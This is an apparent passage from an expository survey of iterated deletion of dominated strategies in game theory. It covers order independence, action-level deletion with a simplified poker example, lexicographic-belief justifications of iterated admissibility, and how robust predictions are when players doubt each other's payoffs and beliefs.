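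But deletion from the full game never leads there. The strategy cf makes the best choice after both a and b, so we can never delete it. More generally, Chen and Micali prove that when we start from the full game, every order of conditional deletion is also an order of distinguishable deletion, and vice versa. Their result therefore covers both kinds of deletion.

The players don't even need to delete strategies in the same order. Suppose player 1 can take 3 or pass to player 2, who can end the game or pass to player 3. If player 2 ends it, players 1 and 2 get 1 and 2. If he passes, player 3 chooses between payoffs of (4, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Player 1 should pass only if player 2 would pass and player 3 would choose (4, 1, 1). Both would be mistakes, and ruling out either one is enough for player 1 to take 3 at once, even if each player keeps strategies that another has ruled out.

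The drawback of Chen and Micali's guarantee is that distinguishable dominance deletes fewer strategies than nice weak dominance. Suppose player 1 chooses between a and b. Choosing b always gives her 1, while a gives her 1 or 0 depending on player 2's next move. Player 2 always gets 0. Then b nicely weakly dominates a, and deleting a leaves only the payoffs (1, 0). But b doesn't distinguishably dominate a, because the two can lead to different endings that both give player 1 a payoff of 1. So a isn't deleted, and the payoffs (0, 0) remain possible.

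The theorem applies to finite games with perfect recall and no chance moves, so it doesn't directly cover Harsanyi's version of a game with private types, in which chance draws the types.

### Deleting single actions

Deleting a strategy may not shrink the game tree, because other strategies may use the same actions. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* therefore studies the deletion of actions. An action is strictly dominated at an information set if another action there, or a random mixture of other actions, gives the player a higher expected payoff whenever play reaches that set. This must hold whatever the other players do and, as in Zhang's action dominance, whatever the player plans to do at her other information sets.

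Finding dominated strategies by listing every strategy in a table can take exponentially many entries in the size of the game tree. For two-player games with perfect recall, the paper gives a test whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. The test works at any information set after which the player has no further moves. Any Nash equilibrium of the game left after deleting weakly dominated actions extends to an equilibrium of the original game, but the deletion may lose some other equilibria.

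The paper applies the test to a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em poker. The first player either bets everything or folds, and if she bets, the second player calls or folds. Each player's two private cards act as a type, and there are 169 types that matter for strategy. Before the cards are dealt, the players must put in 100 and 200 chips, and the larger amount is called the big blind. The table gives the number of hands for which neither action is dominated after repeated deletion:

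| Chips per player, in big blinds | Rounds of deletion | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 84 | 73 |
| 5 | 4 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Deletion settles more hands when the players have fewer chips, partly because the second player doesn't have to win as often for calling to be better than folding. That player has to win about 44% of the time with 8 big blinds, but only a third of the time with 3. Each round of deletion also leaves the opponent with fewer possible strategies, which may settle more hands in the next round.

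A test that compared the worst result of one action with the best result of another would delete nothing with 8 big blinds. Even with two aces, the best starting hand, the first player may lose 1,600 chips by betting everything but loses only 100 by folding. The paper's test deletes so much because it averages over the cards and compares the two actions against the same opposing strategy.

Deletion can also save computing time. In another study that the paper cites, an algorithm failed to solve a three-player game in 24 hours, but found a Nash equilibrium in under 3 seconds after dominated actions were deleted. The paper leaves open how hard it is to find dominated actions when a player moves again later or when there are more than two players.

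## Does the single outcome survive doubt about the other players' payoffs?

A player who has a weakly dominant strategy and knows her own payoffs can ignore any doubt about the other players' payoffs. Repeated deletion is more sensitive to such doubt. When Ann rules out one of Bob's strategies because it is weakly dominated, she relies on knowing his payoffs and on his avoiding such strategies. In the next round Bob relies on Ann having reasoned this way, and each later round adds another assumption of this kind. The outcome survives slight doubt if we can reach it with one round of weak deletion followed by rounds of strict deletion. If it takes a second round of weak deletion, the outcome may not survive even a tiny doubt.

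### Ruling nothing out

A weakly dominated strategy can be a best reply to a belief that rules out some contingencies, so a player has a firm reason to avoid it only if she rules nothing out. If she gives every contingency a positive probability, the strategy that weakly dominates it has a higher expected payoff. Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, call this requirement on beliefs strict coherence and treat it as part of rationality.

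Larry Samuelson pointed out in 1992 that this reason for avoiding weakly dominated strategies conflicts with the reasoning behind further rounds of deletion. A small game shows the conflict (Ann's payoff comes first):

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Ann plays D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

L weakly dominates R, since R gives Bob a lower payoff than L only if Ann plays D. Once we delete R, U is strictly better than D for Ann, so only (U, L) remains. But Bob avoids R only because he thinks Ann might play D. If he followed her reasoning, he would conclude that she won't, and he would have no reason to avoid R. Ann has a similar problem, because she rules nothing out and so should give R some probability, yet she also expects Bob to avoid it.

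Cubitt and Sugden (2009), in *The Reasoning-Based Expected Utility Procedure*, use the term "undercutting problem" for cases where a deleted strategy turns out not to be weakly dominated against the strategies that remain. Their procedure never has to retract a conclusion. It classifies a strategy as permissible if the conclusions so far show that it is a best reply, as impermissible if they show that it isn't, and otherwise leaves it open. Players must then give permissible strategies positive probability and impermissible ones none. In this game L is permissible from the start, so Ann must give it positive probability. The procedure doesn't determine how much, so it stops with R, U and D all open.

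Hillas and Samet (2014), in *Weak Dominance*, ask what follows if it is common knowledge that nobody plays a strategy that is weakly dominated given what that player knows. This first rules out only the combination of D and R, because Bob could still play R if he knew that Ann would play U. If Ann plays D, she can then be sure that Bob plays L, and against L she would do better with U. That rules out D with L too, so Ann must play U, but Bob may play either L or R. Hillas and Samet prove that the order in which we remove such combinations never affects which ones are left.

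### Ranked beliefs

To justify every round of weak deletion, a player's beliefs have to both include and exclude the same strategy. *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) makes this possible with ranked (lexicographic) beliefs, which are finite lists of probability distributions. The player compares her strategies under the first distribution and turns to the next one only to break ties.

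In the game above, let Ann's first distribution make L certain and her second make R certain. She plays U, which gives her 1 instead of 0 under the first distribution. Let Bob's first distribution make U certain and his second make D certain. He is indifferent against U, so he compares his payoffs against D, where L gives him 1 and R gives him 0, and plays L. Neither player rules out any of the other's strategies, and each still treats the other as rational.

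In Brandenburger and colleagues' model, a type is a player's ranked belief about the other's strategy and type. A rational player rules nothing out and chooses a best strategy under her ranked belief. Ann assumes something if she considers it infinitely more likely than its opposite. She can assume that Bob is rational, then also that he is rational and assumes that she is, and so on. They prove that, if the model contains enough types, m steps of this reasoning lead to exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of deleting every weakly dominated strategy.

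"Enough types" means a type for every ranked belief that rules nothing out, and at least one type whose belief rules something out. The second requirement makes sense because if Ann considers everything possible, she should also consider it possible that Bob rules something out.

The following game shows why the number of types matters. Ann can stay out, or go in and play Top or Bottom against Bob, who doesn't see which one she has chosen:

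| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| In, then Top | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In, then Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Out is strictly better for Ann than going in and playing Bottom. Once we delete that plan, Left weakly dominates Right, and after we delete Right, Top gives Ann 3 instead of 2. Repeated weak deletion therefore ends with Top and Left.

Suppose, though, that the model contains only one type of Ann, who expects Right and stays out. Bob assumes that she is rational, so he ranks Out first. Neither Top nor Bottom is rational for this Ann, so he can rank Bottom above Top, in which case he chooses Right. Ann's expectation is then correct, and the players can continue this reasoning through every step while the outcome remains (2, 2). If Bob also allows for an Ann who expects Left, Top is rational for her, while Bottom is rational for no type. He must now rank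 Top above Bottom, and he chooses Left. Brandenburger and colleagues make this argument about a similar game. They use the term "self-admissible sets" for the sets of strategies that can result from unlimited reasoning, with whatever types the model contains.

### Reasoning all the way

Any finite game needs only finitely many rounds of deletion, so finitely many steps of reasoning are enough to justify the strategies that survive. But the number of steps differs from game to game, so a justification that works for every game would have the players reason through infinitely many steps. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that players can't do this if the model has enough types and is continuous, meaning that similar types have similar beliefs. The only exceptions are games where a player's own choice makes no difference to her payoff.

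The obstacle is that Ann's list is finite. She has to consider a rational Bob infinitely more likely than an irrational one, a Bob who also assumes that she is rational infinitely more likely than one who is merely rational, and so on. In a rich continuous model, each of these comparisons takes up another place in her list, so eventually she has no place left for a Bob who reasons one step further.

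Later work looks for a way around this impossibility. *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption* (Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi, 2016) questions the requirement that the distributions in a list must not overlap, but *Common Assumption of Rationality* (Keisler and Lee, 2023) reports that the impossibility remains without it. Keisler and Lee instead drop continuity and show that every game has a discontinuous model with enough types in which players can complete every step of the reasoning. Whenever players can do so in such a model, their choices are exactly the strategies that survive repeated weak deletion. Since Ann's list is finite, she must assume infinitely many of the steps at the same place in it, which is possible only if, from some step on, further reasoning excludes no more types.

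Their model has to fit the particular game. They also find pairs of models that describe the same beliefs, and the same beliefs about beliefs at every level, but players can complete every step of the reasoning in only one of them. The two models differ only in how cautious a player must be to count as assuming something. *Forcing Iterated Admissibility in Strategic Belief Models* (2012) instead weakens the requirement that a model have enough types.

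Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, require less of the players. Before Ann considers that Bob might be irrational, she must take into account every strategy a rational Bob might play, but not every belief he might have. Bob has infinitely many possible beliefs but only finitely many strategies, so a finite list is enough. This justifies repeated weak deletion in every finite game, even when the model contains all possible beliefs about beliefs. The justification also holds if everyone is certain that everyone is cautious, which Brandenburger and colleagues' account does not allow in some games.

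All these justifications depend on unexpected strategies being infinitely unlikely. A player who gives them a probability of one in a thousand may choose differently.

### A slight doubt about payoffs

Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, consider players who know their own payoffs and are almost certain of everyone else's. Each player has an ordinary type and a "crazy" type, who gets 0 whatever happens and so might do anything. They apply repeated weak deletion to this enlarged game and let the probability of crazy types shrink towards zero. The strategies that can survive for the ordinary types are exactly those that survive one round of weak deletion, followed by repeated strict deletion, in the original game.

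In the first round, a player deletes her own weakly dominated strategies and needs to know only her own payoffs. Every later round depends on what the others will do. A small enough chance of odd behaviour by them can't reverse the comparison when one strategy is strictly better than another, but even the smallest chance can make one strategy better when the two tie in the contingencies that remain likely.

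In the game with L and R, the single outcome survives slight doubt about the other players' payoffs. Bob avoids R because of his own payoffs, and Ann prefers U as long as she thinks the probability of R is below one half. The outcome also survives slight doubt in the entry game, where entering is best as long as the probability of a fight is below one half.

In the game with the option to stay out, the second weak round changes the prediction. Bob avoids Right because Left does better if Ann plays Top, but the two tie if she stays out. Suppose he thinks an ordinary Ann will stay out, but there is a 1% chance that Ann is crazy and will go in and play Bottom. Right then gives him 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 2.01, and Left gives him 1.98. If an ordinary Ann expects Right, she stays out, because going in would give her at most 1. The result is (2, 2) instead of (3, 1).

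Making the crazy type rarer doesn't restore the single outcome. Right is better for Bob whenever he considers Bottom more than a third as likely as Top, however unlikely both are. One round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by rounds of deleting strictly dominated ones, removes only Bottom, so Ann may stay out or play Top, and Bob may choose Left or Right.

Voting is fragile for the same reason. In the earlier example, the voters choose between x and y, then between the winner and z. From best to worst, Ann ranks the options x, y, z, Bob ranks them y, z, x, and Carl ranks them z, x, y. Repeated weak deletion elects y, even if the voters see only which option won the first vote. The first round deletes every dishonest last vote, and also Bob's plans to begin with x. Ann should now begin with y, because x would lose to z, but since Bob begins with y, her first vote matters only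 if Carl begins with x.

Suppose Ann is almost sure that Carl will begin with y, and thinks that only an unusual Carl, who likes x best, would do otherwise. That Carl would also support x against z, so x would win with her help, and so she begins with x. But if the ordinary Carl also begins with x, hoping that z will beat it, then z, Ann's last choice, wins.

Börgers (1994), in *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, derives the same procedure without crazy types. He assumes that players maximise expected payoffs, rule nothing out, and have approximate common knowledge of these facts. Roughly, this means that everyone believes them with high probability, everyone believes with high probability that everyone does, and so on. Such players choose exactly the strategies that survive one round of weak elimination followed by rounds of strict elimination. Ordinary probabilities are enough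 here, because a player can think a strategy unlikely and still give it positive probability. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* derives the procedure for game trees from common certainty of rationality.

Even the first round of weak deletion requires players to be sure of their own payoffs. Suppose Bob is almost sure that Ann will play U, so L and R seem equally good to him. If there is one chance in a thousand that R would give him a slightly higher payoff than he thinks, he may prefer R. Dekel and Fudenberg note that if other players may know more about a player's payoffs than the player does, only repeated strict deletion remains justified.

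### Beliefs about beliefs

In Börgers's account, the doubt is small at every level of reasoning. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2007 that much can change if a player has accurate beliefs about payoffs and about the other player's beliefs, but is badly wrong many levels further up.

In the earlier game, two players get 1 each if both choose B, 2 each if both choose C, and 0 if they differ. If these payoffs are common knowledge, either choice may be reasonable. Now suppose that a player could instead be of type 0, with different payoffs that make B strictly dominant. Type 1 has the ordinary payoffs but is sure that the other player is type 0, so she chooses B. Type 2 also has the ordinary payoffs and is sure that the other is type 1, so she chooses B too, and the same argument applies to each later type. Type 100 has the ordinary payoffs, is sure that the other has them, is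 sure that the other is sure of this, and so on for nearly a hundred steps. In practice she is hard to tell apart from someone for whom the payoffs are common knowledge, but B is her only best choice. A chain that starts with a player for whom C is strictly dominant leads to C in the same way.

*Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) summarises Weinstein and Yildiz's general result about rationalizable strategies, which in a game with commonly known payoffs are those that survive repeated strict deletion. The result assumes that, for every strategy, some possible payoffs make it strictly dominant. Then for every rationalizable strategy there are beliefs that agree with the player's own through as many levels as we like, but under which that strategy is the only rationalizable one. Under almost all beliefs, only one strategy is rationalizable.

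The theorem doesn't undermine an outcome that strict deletion alone produces, since each player has only one strategy left. But if several strategies survive strict deletion, weak deletion can't safely choose among them, because any strategy it rejects is the only reasonable choice for some player with almost the same beliefs. In the game with L and R, strict deletion removes nothing, so even D and R can become the only reasonable choices in this way, provided Bob may have slight doubts about his own payoffs.

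### When some information sets may not be reached

The requirement that every strategy be strictly dominant in some case excludes most games in which players move one after another. In the entry game, if the entrant stays out, the ending is the same whether the incumbent planned to fight or to accommodate. The two plans then give the incumbent the same payoff, whatever payoffs we assign to the endings, so neither can be strictly dominant. The same problem arises whenever two strategies differ only at an information set that another player can keep play from reaching.

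Yi-Chun Chen and Antonio Penta each extended the theorem to such games in 2012 by weakening the requirement. Chen works with the table of strategies and keeps Weinstein and Yildiz's notion of rationalizability. Penta requires players to choose well at every information set that their strategy reaches, and allows them private information about payoffs. The players believe at the start that they are all rational, that they all believe this, and so on, but a player who is surprised later may abandon that belief. Both find that slightly different beliefs can single out any rationalizable strategy.

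Wang drops the requirement of rich payoffs altogether and asks which predictions are robust given the payoffs that players consider possible. A prediction is robust if it still includes something the players might reasonably do when the model is slightly wrong about their beliefs. In one of Wang's examples, Ann knows a number w that affects only her own payoffs:

| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
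|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| In, then Top | 3, 3 | w, 0 |
| In, then Bottom | −w, 0 | 3, 3 |

At the start, both players are sure that w is 0, sure that the other is sure, and so on. Every strategy is then rationalizable. Ann goes in if she is confident about Bob's choice, and stays out if she thinks both his choices are equally likely, because going in would then give her 1.5 on average.

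Suppose w could also be 4. If it is, Top is strictly dominant for Ann, since it gives her 3 or 4 and always beats both other plans. A Bob who believes w is 4 plays Left. An Ann who knows w is 0, but thinks Bob believes it is 4, plays Top. Chains of this kind can single out Top and Left but no other strategies. Doubt about w therefore narrows the prediction here, and the sharpest robust prediction is that Ann goes in and plays Top while Bob plays Left.

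If w could also be −4, Bottom would be strictly dominant in that case, and another chain would single out Bottom and Right. If Ann thinks Bob is as likely to believe that w is 4 as that it is −4, she expects Left and Right with equal probability, and staying out is her only best choice. Every strategy can therefore be singled out, and no robust prediction can exclude any of them. The ambiguity that disappears when 4 is the only extra payoff value returns when −4 is also possible.

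Wang also examines Pearce's rationalizability for game trees, in which even a surprised player believes the others are as rational as their moves allow. In the earlier game where Ann could get 2 by staying out, if Bob sees her go in, he reasons that she must be hoping for 3 and plays Left, which leads to (3, 1). Wang proves that such predictions are robust to small errors about the players' initial beliefs, but they still depend on which payoffs the players consider possible at all. If Ann could have payoffs that make Bottom her best plan, a surprised Bob could explain her move that way and play Right.

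Doubt can also concern what the other player knows. In the Beer–Quiche game, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced in 1987, a sender is weak or strong and orders beer or quiche. The receiver sees the order and decides whether to fight. The weak sender prefers quiche and the strong one prefers beer, but both care more about avoiding a fight. The receiver wants to fight only a weak sender. If everyone is certain that the receiver can't see the sender's type, Penta's rationalizability allows either type to order beer or quiche.

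Wang adds the possibility that the receiver recognises the sender's type. A weak sender who expects to be recognised orders quiche, because he will have to fight anyway, while a strong one orders beer. So a receiver who can't recognise the type, but thinks the sender expects to be recognised, fights only those who order quiche. A sender who foresees this orders beer, whether weak or strong. If fewer than half of senders are weak, the sharpest robust prediction is that both types order beer and that the receiver would fight only a sender who ordered quiche. If at least half are weak, the receiver may fight beer drinkers too, so the weak sender may order either, while the strong one still orders beer.
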